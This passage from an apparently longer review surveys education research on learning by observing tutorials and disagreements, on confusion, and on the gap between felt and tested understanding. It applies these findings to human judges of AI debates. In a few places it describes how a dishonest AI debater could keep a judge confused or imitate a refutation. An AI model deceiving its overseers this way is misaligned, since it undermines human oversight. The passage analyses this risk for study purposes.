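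Each student then took a second test alone. Of its 29 questions, 18 resembled the workbook problems and 11 were transfer questions about unfamiliar situations. On these 11, the tutees improved by 1.07 standard deviations (*d*) and the students who had watched tutoring by 1.08. Students who had watched a lecture improved by 0.36, which could have been due to chance.

For the difference between the two groups of observers, Chi and colleagues print *d* = 0.07, which would mean that the kind of video hardly mattered. This figure must be a mistake. They also report a *t* statistic of 2.05 with 38 degrees of freedom, and with 20 students in each group that gives

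$$d = t\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}} = 2.05\sqrt{\frac{1}{20}+\frac{1}{20}} \approx 0.65$$

The same formula reproduces the 1.07 printed for the tutees. An effect of 0.65 is substantial, and the number printed in its place may be a slip for 0.7.

The evidence for this effect is still weak. A *t* of 2.05 barely reaches the usual threshold for significance, and the calculation treats the 40 students as independent although they learned in 20 pairs. Partners who discuss every answer tend to get the same things right and wrong, so 20 pairs provide less evidence than 40 people working alone. And with only ten tutees, the study could easily have missed an advantage of tutoring over watching.

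The second study, of 40 junior high school students, did not replicate the result. Those who watched tutoring learned less than those who received it, and no more than those who watched a lecture. Muldner and colleagues suggest this was because the younger pairs talked so little. In the college study, pairs who watched tutoring made more substantive comments than pairs who watched a lecture, but the younger pairs made few in either condition. This explanation fits Chi's account of learning, though the younger students may also have found the subject or the tutor's language too difficult.

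### The observer's own activity

Chi's account is called ICAP, after four ways a student can engage with a lesson: interactive, constructive, active and passive. Ines, the judge in the road-salt debate, would be passive if she only read the transcript, however attentively. She would be active if she copied out the sentence about −21 °C, because she would be doing something with the material but adding nothing to it. She would be constructive if she came up with an idea the debaters had not supplied, for example by working out what would happen to a barrel of brine. She and Paul would both be interactive if they argued about the barrel and each built on or challenged what the other said.

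ICAP predicts that students learn more deeply as they move from passive to active to constructive to interactive learning. Chi and colleagues consider questions that call for deeper knowledge the only fair test of this prediction, since a student who was merely attentive may be able to answer a shallow question. To support the prediction, they cite an earlier study in which tutors were not allowed to give feedback or tailored help and could only prompt students with questions such as "What were you thinking there?" These students learned as much as students in a previous study whose tutors could teach as they liked.

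The recordings from the college study of diffusion give more direct evidence about observers. Chi and colleagues first counted the tutors' deep questions, gestures and detailed corrections and the pupils' questions and mistakes, among other things, to see what predicted learning. None correlated reliably with how much the observers learned. But for features found only in the tutoring videos, they had just ten pairs to compare, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.63 to be significant. Deep questions may still help, and Driscoll and colleagues had found a benefit when they varied the questions deliberately.

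Covering more concepts was no advantage. Tutors covered an average of 14.5 relevant concepts in a lecture but only 10.9 in a tutoring session, because they had to spend time on whatever the pupil found difficult. The pupils brought up another 3.6 themselves.

Students who watched tutoring made 45 substantive comments each, compared with 28 for those who watched a lecture. Pairs who watched tutoring answered about 17 of the 22 workbook questions in their own words and copied the other five answers from the video. Pairs who watched a lecture copied about half. Across all 20 pairs, those who made more comments tended to learn more, with a correlation of 0.50.

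The researchers assigned the videos at random, so the videos probably did cause the difference in how much people talked. It is less certain that talking caused the learning. Students who understand more have more to say, and anything else that made the tutoring videos better would also increase both comments and learning. An experiment could settle this by having some observers of the same video discuss it and others stay silent.

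Chi and colleagues also found that pairs watching a tutoring session referred to the pupil's words about nine times and to the tutor's only four. The pairs were more likely to add ideas of their own when discussing the pupil. Half-finished and mistaken answers may leave observers more to work out than a polished explanation does. Observers also asked each other more questions when the pupil in the video asked more, which suggests that they were partly imitating the pupil.

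ICAP classifies people by their visible behavior. A student who silently checks every step counts as passive, and a pair confidently discussing a mistaken idea could count as interactive. So a researcher cannot tell from a debate judge's silence whether the judge has thought about the argument.

### Does the partner matter?

Muldner, Dybvig and colleagues (2011) tested 65 eighth-graders on diffusion in *Learning by Observing Tutorial Dialogue versus Monologue Collaboratively or Alone*, published three years before the study with college students. Some students watched a tutoring session and others watched a lecture by the same tutor, either alone or with a classmate. They had no workbook but could experiment with a simulation of the molecules. The researchers measured each student's gain as a share of the possible improvement, so going from 20% to 60% counted the same as going from 80% to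 90%. Students in pairs gained 21.0%, and those who watched alone gained 5.5%.

Nearly all of this learning was on questions that the videos had addressed directly, such as whether a dye molecule can move back to where it came from. Pairs gained 41% on these questions, and lone observers gained 22%. Students who watched tutoring gained 39%, against 24% for those who watched a lecture, and the benefit of tutoring was clearest among those who watched alone. Other questions required the eighth-graders to go well beyond the video, for example to explain why oxygen and carbon dioxide cross the membrane of a cell. The video had explained random movement but had never mentioned cells. The average gain on such questions was 2%, and neither having a partner nor watching tutoring instead of a lecture made a reliable difference.

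A classroom experiment described on LearnLab's *Craig observing* page involved 64 physics students at the US Naval Academy. Some pairs watched a tutor helping a student, while other pairs and some lone students watched the tutor solve the problems and explain the steps. As they watched, all of them worked on problems in Andes, a tutoring program. An early report, *Learning from collaboratively observing videos* (2007), found gains on multiple-choice questions in every condition but no differences between conditions. In the team's fuller 2009 paper, as Chen describes it, pairs who watched the tutoring gained more than pairs who watched the tutor solve problems. Among students who watched the tutor solve problems, having a partner did not help. No lone students watched the tutoring, so the experiment can't show whether those pairs' gains depended on having a partner.

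Reviewers disagree about the result of another experiment, from 2004. Muldner and colleagues say that pairs learned no more than lone observers, while Chen reports that pairs did better. Both say that the pairs talked very little.

Chen crossed the two factors again with pupils at a rural junior high school in China, 60 of whom provided complete results. The lesson was about memory, sleep and diet. Chen first recorded a tutoring session with a 12-year-old and then a lecture that contained the same deep questions and mentioned the same misconceptions. On a test marked out of 150, pupils who watched the tutoring session in pairs gained 49.5 points, and those who watched it alone gained 21.4. Pupils who watched the lecture gained 37.1 points in pairs and 28.0 alone. After Chen adjusted for earlier scores, watching with a partner added about 30 points for the tutoring video and only one point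 for the lecture.

The design favoured pupils who watched the tutoring in pairs, so the result is weaker support for watching dialogue in pairs than it looks. The tutoring video was seven minutes longer than the lecture. Pupils watched the lecture on one day and the tutoring on the next, so some of the questions may have got around the school. The pairs also discussed a set of tasks that closely matched the test, and 14 of the 15 test questions tested recall of the video. Pupils who had watched the tutoring in pairs also spent longer on the final test. When Chen took that time into account, the four groups no longer differed significantly, although people may well take longer over a test because they remember more.

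Pupils' enjoyment of the video was a poor guide to how much they learned. Seven pupils scored no better after the video than before it, and six of them gave it the highest rating for enjoyment. Six of the seven had watched alone.

Together, the experiments are fairly good evidence that people learn more from watching a lesson if they have a partner and a task. It is less clear whether they learn more from watching a conversation than a lecture. Chen's review also includes a 2018 study of 280 students in a physiology course, in which those with low grades did better on quizzes after a lecture video than after a dialogue.

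### AI-generated conversations

Two-voice lessons have become easy to make. Google's NotebookLM can turn an uploaded article into a recording of two synthetic hosts discussing it. *Evaluating AI-Generated Podcasts Versus Traditional Reading for Learning From Medical Articles*, the protocol for a trial with doctors in training, likens the format to one host quizzing or interviewing the other. Unlike the pupils in Chi's videos, neither host is trying to learn anything.

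*PAIGE* (Do and Bin Shafqat, 2024) compared textbook chapters with AI-generated podcasts based on them, in an experiment with 180 American college students. Some podcasts were personalised to the student's major and interests, and others were the same for everyone. Students enjoyed the podcasts more than the textbook. They also learned more from the personalised ones, but only in some subjects. The improvement therefore seems to have depended on fitting the material to the listener, which a recording of someone else's conversation doesn't do.

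Evidence from a whole course is more encouraging but harder to interpret. *Verified, not generated* (2026) describes a 2026 study by Rezvani of a university course in management information systems. Exam scores were higher in a semester when students had NotebookLM podcasts and study guides than in a semester without them. But the two semesters had different students, and the study guides alone could have produced the improvement. Within the podcast semester, students who used the recordings more also did better, but this could be because hard-working students use whatever is available.

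Some researchers have tried to give the listener more to do. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-guided Reflection on Learning Outcomes* (2025), 36 undergraduates spent about 15 minutes with an interactive AI podcast on philosophy, with or without prompts to reflect, and then answered ten questions from a textbook. Because everyone had the podcast, the study can test whether the prompts helped but not whether the conversation did.

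None of these comparisons is between a conversation and a monologue. To test that difference, researchers would have to present the same material to one group as a conversation and to another as a monologue, as Driscoll and colleagues did with their virtual tutor in 2003. They would also have to ask about new situations, because the eighth-graders who had watched the diffusion video could answer questions about the dye but not about the cell.

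### How a debate differs from a tutorial

An observer of a tutorial knows whom to believe. In the college study of diffusion, tutors had to score at least 80% on a test of the subject before teaching. An observer who can't follow the explanation can accept the tutor's conclusion and will usually be right. A judge who can't follow a debate still has to choose which debater to believe, and one of them is arguing for a false answer.

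The speakers in a tutorial also share a goal. Tutors notice where a pupil is stuck and slow down. In the diffusion study, two tutorials by the same tutor differed in length by almost eight minutes on average, while two lectures by the same tutor differed by just over one minute. An honest debater has a similar reason to help a confused judge, but a dishonest one may do better by keeping the judge confused, for example with a long argument whose flaw nobody can locate.

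Mistakes come up in tutorials too, but the tutor corrects them and the pupil usually accepts the correction. If a pupil says that dye molecules are trying to spread out evenly, the observer soon hears that molecules don't try to do anything. In a debate, a debater who makes a false statement defends it, perhaps until the end. The judge has to work out which side is right before learning anything, and a judge who decides wrongly may remember the false explanation.

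A debate also has no learner. The observers in Chi's studies talked mainly about the learner on the screen, whose difficulties resembled their own. Two debaters who both know the subject well may never stumble over the point that puzzles the judge. But they speak to the judge, whereas a tutor in a recording speaks to someone else. In the procedure that Michael and colleagues used, the judge can interrupt with questions and must keep restating the probabilities, which is closer to solving workbook problems than to sitting through a lecture. The judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment only read a transcript, so their position was mostly like that of the lone observers who scored little better than people with a textbook.

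Even a judge who asks questions may not ask the kind that help them learn. Asking the first road-salt debater where a figure came from could expose a bluff and settle the verdict, but the judge would learn about the barrel of brine only by asking why adding more salt eventually stops helping.

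## Experiments in which the overheard speakers disagree

A tutor and a pupil usually agree in the end, so an observer rarely has to decide between them. From 2011, the psychologists D'Mello, Lehman, Pekrun and Graesser and their colleagues reported experiments in which two speakers contradicted each other and then asked the learner who was right. This put the learner in nearly the same position as a debate judge. The researchers also tested what the learner had understood.

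### Asking the learner who is right

*Confusion* (D'Mello and Graesser, 2014) describes three of these experiments. Learners at a computer discussed short descriptions of scientific studies, many of them flawed, with two animated characters, a tutor named Dr. Williams and a fellow student named Chris. *Interventions to Regulate Confusion during Learning* (Lehman, 2014) gives the example of a study in which a miraculous diet pill caused large weight loss within a month. The learner and the two characters discussed whether its control group was suitable.

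The researchers scripted the characters' opinions in four ways. In control trials, both characters were right. In the other trials, only the tutor was right, only the student was right, or both were wrong. The characters then asked the learner to choose an answer.

The researchers expected a contradiction to help people learn by confusing them. D'Mello and Graesser argue that people become confused when new information doesn't fit what they already believe. This confusion draws their attention to the mismatch, and they may then stop and work out what is wrong. In D'Mello and Graesser's view, people learn from this effort, not from the feeling of confusion. The pair cite an earlier study of physics tutoring in which students rarely learned a concept unless they had first got stuck, no matter what the tutor explained.

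The contradictions confused people, although learners were reluctant to admit it. This reluctance seems common. When D'Mello and Graesser searched 1,167 responses that learners had typed to a computer tutor, they found "I'm confused" only once. They therefore also looked for confusion in the learners' answers. In a version with a tutor and a student, learners usually chose correctly when both characters were right and wrongly when both were wrong. When the characters disagreed, learners did about as well as chance. This measure is indirect, since the score would be the same if half the learners confidently believed the tutor and half confidently believed the student.

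Learners who were confused by a contradiction gained substantially more than they did in control trials, while those who were not confused gained no more. D'Mello and Graesser report this pattern on multiple-choice tests and on transfer tests, in some of which learners had to find flaws in studies very different from the ones they had discussed.

### Two students instead of a tutor and a student

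Unlike two AI debaters, a tutor and a student differ in authority. Lehman and Graesser (2014), in *Impact of Agent Role on Confusion Induction and Learning*, repeated the experiment with two student characters, Mary and Chris. Each of the 32 undergraduates had four conversations on different topics, one for each combination of Mary and Chris being right or wrong.

In the diet-pill conversation, people who took the pill had lost ten pounds in a month, while people who took nothing had lost no weight. Mary thought the groups weren't comparable, and Chris thought they were. The questions became more specific over four rounds, from whether the learner would recommend the pill to a friend to whether the control group should have taken some kind of pill too. The characters stated their opinions but hardly argued for them, so learners had to supply most of the reasoning. After the fourth question,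 the learner read a short explanation of the concept and answered that question again.

After the four conversations, learners looked for the flaws in eight new studies, choosing from a list of eight possible problems. Four of the studies, the near-transfer items, had the same structure as those in the conversations but different details. The other four, the far-transfer items, differed in both structure and details. Finally, the learners watched recordings of their own faces and screens and said what they had felt at 56 set moments.

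The table shows how often learners reported confusion at those moments, how often they answered the fourth question correctly, and what share of them found the flaw in a near-transfer study. Lehman and Graesser split the near-transfer results at the median confusion rating.

| Who was right | Reported confusion | Fourth question | Near transfer, more confused | Near transfer, less confused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
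| Both | 11.3% | 65.6% | 27.3% | 57.1% |
| Mary only | 15.9% | 68.8% | 64.7% | 53.3% |
| Chris only | 11.8% | 71.9% | 60.0% | 47.1% |
| Neither | 15.0% | 50.0% | 22.2% | 50.0% |

By the fourth question, learners who had heard a disagreement chose the right answer about as often as learners who had heard two correct opinions. Half the learners were right even when both characters were wrong, so they weren't simply following the characters. In the version with a tutor, learners had done worse than chance in that situation. Lehman and Graesser suggest that people may be more sceptical of two students. They can't fully explain why learners reported more confusion when only Mary was right than when only Chris was, but the characters' sex or speaking order may have contributed.

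In the near-transfer studies, the more confused learners did much better if they had heard a disagreement. However, the difference depends heavily on how badly these learners did when both characters were right. They scored 27.3%, which must be 3 people out of 11, since each row has 32 learners. Less confused learners who heard the same two correct opinions scored 57.1%, nearly as high as the confused learners who heard a disagreement. Anyone who stays confused while two speakers agree on the truth probably found the topic hard to begin with. Because the researchers could assign only the contradictions and not the confusion, they may partly have compared people who struggled with people who didn't.

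Among all learners, confused or not, about 59% found the flaw when only Mary had been right, 53% when only Chris had, and 47% when both had. These differences are not significant. Lehman and Graesser call the combined effect of contradiction and confusion significant, but the *p*-value they print is 0.067, above the usual limit of 0.05. The chi-squared statistic beside it, 11.1 with 7 degrees of freedom, corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.13. They found no reliable effect on the far-transfer studies. The three earlier experiments showed the same general pattern, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but those researchers couldn't assign learners to be confused either.

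Confusion also seems not to have helped when neither character was right. Only 4 of the 18 more confused learners in that condition found the flaw afterwards. The confused learners had noticed that something was wrong, but nobody in the conversation had offered the correct view. A debate with one honest side at least avoids this problem.

### Confusion that passes and confusion that lasts

Judges may also stay confused until the end of a debate. According to the University of Memphis paper *Confusion During Learning*, confusion is an opportunity for deep learning but doesn't guarantee it. D'Mello and Graesser think there is a useful middle range. People overlook a small discrepancy, while a large one can overwhelm them. If they stay confused for too long, they become frustrated and eventually bored.

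D'Mello and Graesser tested part of this account with everyday devices. People studied illustrated explanations of toasters, doorbells and locks, then tried to diagnose a fault. In one problem, a key turns in a cylinder lock but the bolt doesn't move. Afterwards, they watched videos of their own faces and rated how confused they had been from moment to moment. Some people's confusion peaked and then fell as they partly solved the problem, while other people's kept rising slowly. Those who had partly resolved their confusion did significantly better on a later test of how the device worked. But someone who is good at understanding devices will both resolve the confusion and do well on the test, so the result does not show that resolving confusion caused the better scores.

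In another experiment, the same researchers had a computer tutor tell some learners who had answered correctly that they were wrong. These learners reported more confusion than learners who received accurate feedback, and they spent longer on an explanatory text. They also learned more, but only if they had reported being confused by the feedback. False information can evidently make people study harder when a reliable explanation is available.

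Lehman asked 105 undergraduates what helps them when they are confused. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated more information 5.15, feedback on their answers 4.88, the correct answer 4.82, and a short break 3.64. Lehman also examined 50 tutoring sessions and found that expert tutors most often responded to confusion with direct instruction. A judge can ask a debater for more information but has no trusted source of feedback or correct answers.

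Lehman then ran two experiments on ways to help learners confused by a contradiction. Whether they resolved their confusion depended on their effort, and they learned when the help gave them a chance to stop and think about the concept. This suggests that judges need time as well as good arguments. The penalty that Michael and colleagues imposed for each extra round may have discouraged judges from staying with a point they hadn't understood.

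### A clear lecture that taught little

People often fail to notice that an explanation contradicts what they believe. Derek Muller, a physicist then at the University of Sydney, studied this problem with videos about Newton's first and second laws of motion. After a ball leaves a juggler's hand, gravity is the only force on it, apart from air resistance. The ball keeps rising for a while because it is already moving. Many students instead think the hand gives the ball an upward force that stays in it and gradually fades until it balances gravity at the top.

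In *Saying the wrong thing* (2008), Muller, Bewes and colleagues randomly assigned first-year physics students to one of four videos. The shortest was a lecture containing only correct physics. A longer lecture added interesting material that the test didn't cover, such as advice to practise juggling with scarves because they fall slowly. In the refutation video, a single speaker stated common misconceptions and explained why they were wrong. In the dialogue video, a student voiced the same misconceptions as sincere beliefs, and a tutor's questions led the student to see the problem. For example, the tutor asked why a ball doesn't stay at the top of its path if the forces on it balance there.

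The students answered the same 26 questions before and after their video. The videos directly answered 12 of them, and the other 14 required students to apply the principles to new situations.

| Video | Students | Length (min:s) | Median score before | Median score after | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise lecture | 91 | 7:02 | 8 | 9 | 1.77 |
| Longer lecture | 95 | 11:22 | 8 | 12 | 2.41 |
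| Refutation | 86 | 9:33 | 7.5 | 14 | 4.41 |
| Dialogue | 92 | 11:22 | 8.5 | 16 | 4.77 |

Scores varied widely and unevenly, so the change in a median can differ much from the mean gain. On either measure, students learned more from the videos that raised misconceptions. The dialogue outperformed the concise lecture by 0.83 standard deviations, and the refutation outperformed it by 0.79. Extra time doesn't explain this, because students learned less from the longer lecture, which lasted exactly as long as the dialogue. Having two speakers doesn't explain it either, because the refutation worked almost as well with one speaker who stated and refuted the misconceptions.

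These 364 students remained from an original 678 after Muller and colleagues removed those who hadn't finished, had watched more than one video or had rushed the tests, among other reasons. Students worked unsupervised, and those who gave up on a dull lecture may have differed from those who gave up on a dialogue. However, the four groups were similar in size and in their scores beforehand, which makes a large distortion less likely. The researchers tested the students straight after the video, so the experiment can't show how long the gains lasted. Many students also still had a lot to learn, with a median score afterwards of only 23% in the course for those with little previous physics.

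The students' confidence did not show which videos had taught them more. Muller and Sharma report in *Tackling misconceptions in introductory physics using multimedia presentations* that students in their 2006 mechanics study also rated how confident they were in their answers on a seven-point scale. Average confidence rose by 0.6 to 0.7 points with each of the four videos, although students who saw a refutation or a dialogue learned about twice as much as the others.

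Muller, Sharma and Reimann (2008), in *Raising cognitive load with linear multimedia to promote conceptual change*, describe two experiments with a total of 272 students. In the first, students who watched a dialogue about misconceptions reported more mental effort than students who watched a lecture, and also scored higher afterwards. In 2007, Muller and Sharma added a nine-point effort scale to the mechanics study and also found that students put more effort into misconception-based videos. Mental effort may therefore be a better sign of learning than confidence, though people can also work hard at something and fail to understand it.

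Muller and Sharma attribute the lecture's failure partly to how easy it was to follow. The words and situations were familiar, the sentences were short, and students believed they already knew the general idea. Some told Muller that they didn't need to pay much attention, according to THE Journal's *Helll-ooo! Watching Videos Does Not Necessarily Lead to Learning* (2015). So they missed the places where the lecture contradicted what they believed.

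Even when students noticed a correct idea, an older and stronger one competed with it in memory. In one part of the lecture, a hand pushes a book across a table. To start the book moving, the hand must push harder than friction pushes back, but once the book moves at a constant speed, the two forces are equal. Students who believed that motion always needs a net force remembered the first point, which fit their belief, and applied it to the whole movement. Afterwards, they reported that the video had presented their own view.

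A video that states the misconception makes this mistake harder to make, because the student hears both accounts of the same event and can see that they conflict. The opposing answers in a debate also let the judge see the conflict, provided that one debater happens to express what the judge believes.

### What choosing and correction contribute

Muller's students learned from a disagreement without having to choose a side while they watched, so choosing isn't necessary if someone settles the disagreement. In the experiments with animated characters, learners had to choose in every condition, including the control trials. These experiments show what happened when researchers added a contradiction to a task that already required a choice, but not how much choosing adds.

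Choosing could still help a judge in two ways. Lehman and Graesser note that learners often ignore a contradiction or reinterpret one of the claims to remove the conflict, which is harder to do when somebody asks which claim is right. Hearing a false statement can also make people more likely to remember it later as true, and choosing may limit this harm. *The Potential Benefits of Truth Checking as a Learning Activity* (Arcos, Hausman and Storm, 2023) cites several studies in which people picked up less misinformation if they had to check whether statements were true, as a debate judge has to do throughout a debate.

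Most of the evidence that disagreement improves understanding, however, comes from experiments in which someone corrected the errors. Muller's tutor corrected every misconception before the video ended, so no group saw one go uncorrected. D'Mello and Graesser write that their team corrected all misleading information during the conversations. Lehman adds that only the last of the team's three experiments included an explanatory text, and that confused learners in that experiment did better on a difficult transfer test. In the first two, which had no such text, confused learners did better on other measures of learning. Some gains may therefore not require a full explanation, but the researchers had still corrected the false statements.

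Lehman and Graesser's experiment with two student characters comes closer to a debate, because they did not tell learners which statements were false until after the final test. But every learner had read the explanatory text before that test. None of these experiments shows what people learn from a disagreement that nobody settles for them.

Whether an explanation follows matters most for judges who choose wrongly. About 30% of the learners who heard Mary and Chris disagree answered the fourth question incorrectly, but they got the explanation immediately afterward. A judge who sides with the wrong debater may not get one.

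An honest debater can provide a correction, and a judge like Ines, who follows the point about brine, may learn from it much as Muller's students learned from the refutation. But a dishonest debater can copy the form of a refutation, for example by calling the −21 °C limit a common misconception and fluently explaining why. Even honest refutations sometimes fail. Muller and colleagues mention earlier studies in which some readers found support for their misconceptions in texts written to refute them, because the refutation was too indirect or the readers lacked the skills to follow it.

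Researchers could separate the effect of judging from the effect of correction by asking some people to judge a debate and others only to read it, then telling half of each group the right answer and why it was right. A week later, everyone would answer new questions that depended on the same ideas. This would take little extra work in a debate experiment, since the researchers already have an answer key. The people who were never told the answer would be the most informative group, because debate is meant to help with questions that have no answer key.

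## Studies that compare felt with tested understanding

Muller's students became about equally confident whichever physics video they watched, although some videos taught them much more than others. Other researchers have studied this gap between confidence and understanding directly, by asking people how well they understand something and then testing them on it.

### Rating, explaining and rating again

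In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's belief that they can explain how something works in more detail than they can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote an explanation in which each step had to cause the next. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again. Across several versions of the experiment, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before.

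Paul, the judge who sided with the right debater because of the engineers' manual, might rate his understanding of road salt a 5. If he then had to write down why salt melts ice, he might write "the salt mixes with the ice", get stuck, and lower his rating to a 3.

People overestimate their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. One reason may be that they mistake knowing how to use something for knowing how it works, because the same question can be about either. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker, and who wants instructions rather than an account of short-range radio waves.

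In three preregistered experiments, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) found that people who tried to explain one thing also lowered their ratings of how well they understood things they hadn't explained. Copying out text lowered ratings too, by about half as much. Some of the drop may therefore come from a general loss of confidence, or from a tendency to give lower ratings the second time, rather than from noticing a particular gap.

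The kind of explanation could matter as well. According to the abstract of a 2013 study by Fernbach, Rogers, Fox and Sloman, which Kling quotes in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, people who explained in detail how a political policy would work became less sure that they understood it and more moderate about it, but people who listed reasons for supporting or opposing it did not. If the same is true of debates, judges who write down why they chose a side may keep an inflated opinion of their understanding, because they can write "the other debater dodged the question" without explaining anything about salt. But the evidence is shaky. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports three preregistered replications, with 306, 405 and 343 participants, that failed to reproduce the main political findings. Two of them repeated the experiment comparing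 explanations with reasons.

### Polished lectures and active classes

A good lecture can also leave people misjudging how much they have learned. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching introductory physics at Harvard. Experienced, highly rated instructors lectured in the passive classes and, in the active classes, followed best practices for getting students to do more of the work themselves. The content and handouts were identical, the researchers assigned students at random, and the instructor did not try to persuade them that either method was better. As Meristem explains in *Actively engaged students don't realise how much they're learning*, each student took one class of each kind, so the result can't be due to one group having more confident students.

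The students learned more in the active classes but felt they had learned more from the lectures. The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning* lists statements they rated, including "I feel like I learned a great deal from this lecture" and "I enjoyed this lecture". The researchers repeated the experiment the following semester and got the same results. Almost 150 students found the lectures more enjoyable and easier to follow.

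Deslauriers and McCarty, in *Are students learning as much as they think they are?*, advise teachers to tell students that their "cognitive struggle is a sign of deep learning". Students in an active class notice every point where they get stuck, and may conclude that they aren't learning. But people also struggle when they are lost, and in D'Mello and Graesser's study of locks and toasters, those who stayed confused did worse on the later test. Deslauriers and McCarty's experiment also compared whole classes, which differed in how much the students did as well as in how polished the teaching was, so it can't show how much of the misplaced confidence came from polish alone.

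Students sometimes prefer the teaching that works best. *Comparing active teaching to hybrid lecture-based method for learning radiology basics* found that students rated a partly lecture-based course 9.7 out of 10 for usefulness, against 7.3 for a fully active one. They also improved more in the partly lecture-based course, both immediately and some time later. In *A Randomized Crossover Design to Assess Learning Impact and Student Preference*, students strongly preferred online lectures to online activities. Their average gains on a five-point scale were 1.54 points with the lectures and 1.24 with the activities, but the difference wasn't significant in any of the four modules. Students at Harvard, by contrast, preferred the less effective teaching, so a preference for lectures doesn't show how much students learned from them.

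### Half an hour of work after a video

If people overrate their understanding because nothing has tested it, giving them a task should bring the rating down. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025), in *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, tried this with trainee primary school teachers in Germany. In the first of two experiments, 244 students watched a seven-and-a-half-minute video about how energy can change form, move from place to place and become less useful while the total stays the same. Some students then had 30 minutes to apply these ideas to a car driving uphill and to a wind turbine powering a lamp. The others only watched the video.

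The students rated statements such as "I need to learn more on the concept of energy" on a five-point scale, and the researchers used these ratings to calculate how well the students thought they understood. The students also took a 20-question test, which used different examples from those in the video.

After the video, felt understanding averaged 3.60 among the students who were about to do the task and 3.59 among the others. Spending half an hour applying the ideas in the task lowered the first group's average to 3.30. It did not measurably improve their understanding, since they scored 49% on the test and the students who had only watched the video scored 50%.

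To check whether a lower opinion was also a more accurate one, Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer calculated the correlation between students' ratings and their test scores. It was 0.36 in the group that did the task and 0.21 in the group that didn't. They take the difference as a sign of better self-assessment, but with about 90 students in each group, it could easily be due to chance.

The second experiment, with 175 students, added an easier task in which students recalled the four ideas and explained them using the video's own examples. In the table, felt understanding is on a scale from 1 to 5, and students took the tests about a month before the video and in the same session as it.

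| Group | Felt understanding after video | Felt understanding after task | Test score before | Test score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied the ideas to new examples | 3.57 | 3.21 | 41% | 57% |
| Recalled the video | 3.70 | 3.53 | 44% | 60% |
| Video only | 3.57 | no task | 29% | 49% |

Applying the ideas lowered students' felt understanding significantly more than recalling them did. A student who can repeat the video's account of a diver on a platform may not notice a gap in their understanding until asked about a wind turbine. The size of the drop is harder to judge because students answered somewhat different questions after the task than after the video. This matters less when comparing the two tasks, since the questions changed in the same way for both groups.

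Neither task clearly improved learning. The students who only watched the video gained 20 percentage points, compared with 16 for each of the other groups, but they started lower and had more room to improve.

A month later, only 48 of the students in these three groups completed the last survey. Those who had only watched the video now rated their understanding lowest, at 2.49, compared with 3.10 for those who had applied the ideas and 2.92 for those who had recalled them. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer suggest that the video-only group was more self-critical because it had known more to begin with, but their own figures show that it had known less. They also report a correlation between ratings and scores of 0.50 among students who had done a task and 0.03 among the others. This is weak evidence that the tasks had a lasting benefit, because there were only 31 students in one group and 17 in the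 other. The short-term fall in felt understanding is much better established.

The students who scored lowest in the first experiment overrated themselves most. Some of this overrating would appear even if everyone judged themselves equally well. A low score on an imperfect test is partly bad luck, so the people with the lowest scores usually know a little more than their scores suggest. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that researchers still disagree about how much of poor performers' overconfidence comes from this statistical effect.

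A false explanation can still make people feel they understand a subject. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer cite an experiment by Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2023), *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, in which a video presented common misconceptions as correct physics and viewers still believed they had understood the subject well. They had understood what the video told them and mistook this for understanding the physics. A judge who carefully follows a dishonest debater's explanation could make the same mistake.

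### Do AI explanations help people understand?

Some studies of AI explanations measure only how well people think they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven pictures of the kind engineers use to see what influenced an AI system's prediction. One was a photograph of a circuit board with a bright patch over the part that looked faulty. Participants saw each picture both alone and with a written explanation by OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. On a five-point scale, their agreement with "I understand how the model works" averaged 3.61 without the explanations and 3.96 with them. Their trust in the predictions rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

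All of these results are ratings. Nobody had to predict the system's output for another circuit board, so the participants may have understood more or only felt that they did. Some explanations also contained reasons to trust the system that were unrelated to how it worked. For example, the text beside the circuit board mentioned that such pictures had helped inspectors find 93% of defects instead of 82%.

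Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested people after taking explanations away. Their 189 participants chose the ages at which imaginary Americans should start claiming Social Security, the state pension, to receive the most money over their lifetimes. In ten practice cases, everyone saw the best ages after answering. One group got no explanations, and another got explanations that contained no new information, such as that claiming at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual". A third group got useful explanations, for example that someone with a long life ahead should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Participants then did ten new cases without explanations and earned bonuses for accurate answers.

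On the test, people who had received useful explanations were wrong by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for those given empty explanations and 2.87 for those given none. People with useful explanations did clearly better than those with empty ones. Compared with people given no explanation, they earned significantly higher bonuses, but their errors were not significantly smaller (*p* = 0.073). Yet the two groups that had received explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent that supplied them.

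Satisfaction is only a rough measure of felt understanding, since one of the statements participants rated was "I enjoyed the AI agent." Participants also rated whether the explanations had helped them understand the cases. These ratings did not differ conclusively between useful and empty explanations, but people who gave higher ratings tended to make smaller errors, with a correlation of −0.32. The correlation may overstate how informative the ratings were, because participants had seen how far off each of their test answers was before they filled in the survey, and some may have based their ratings on those results.

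Shymanski and colleagues also mention a 2021 experiment in which Chromik and colleagues asked people to rate their understanding of an AI system before and after a test on how it worked. The ratings fell after the test, much as Rozenblit and Keil's participants lowered theirs after trying to explain how a zip works.

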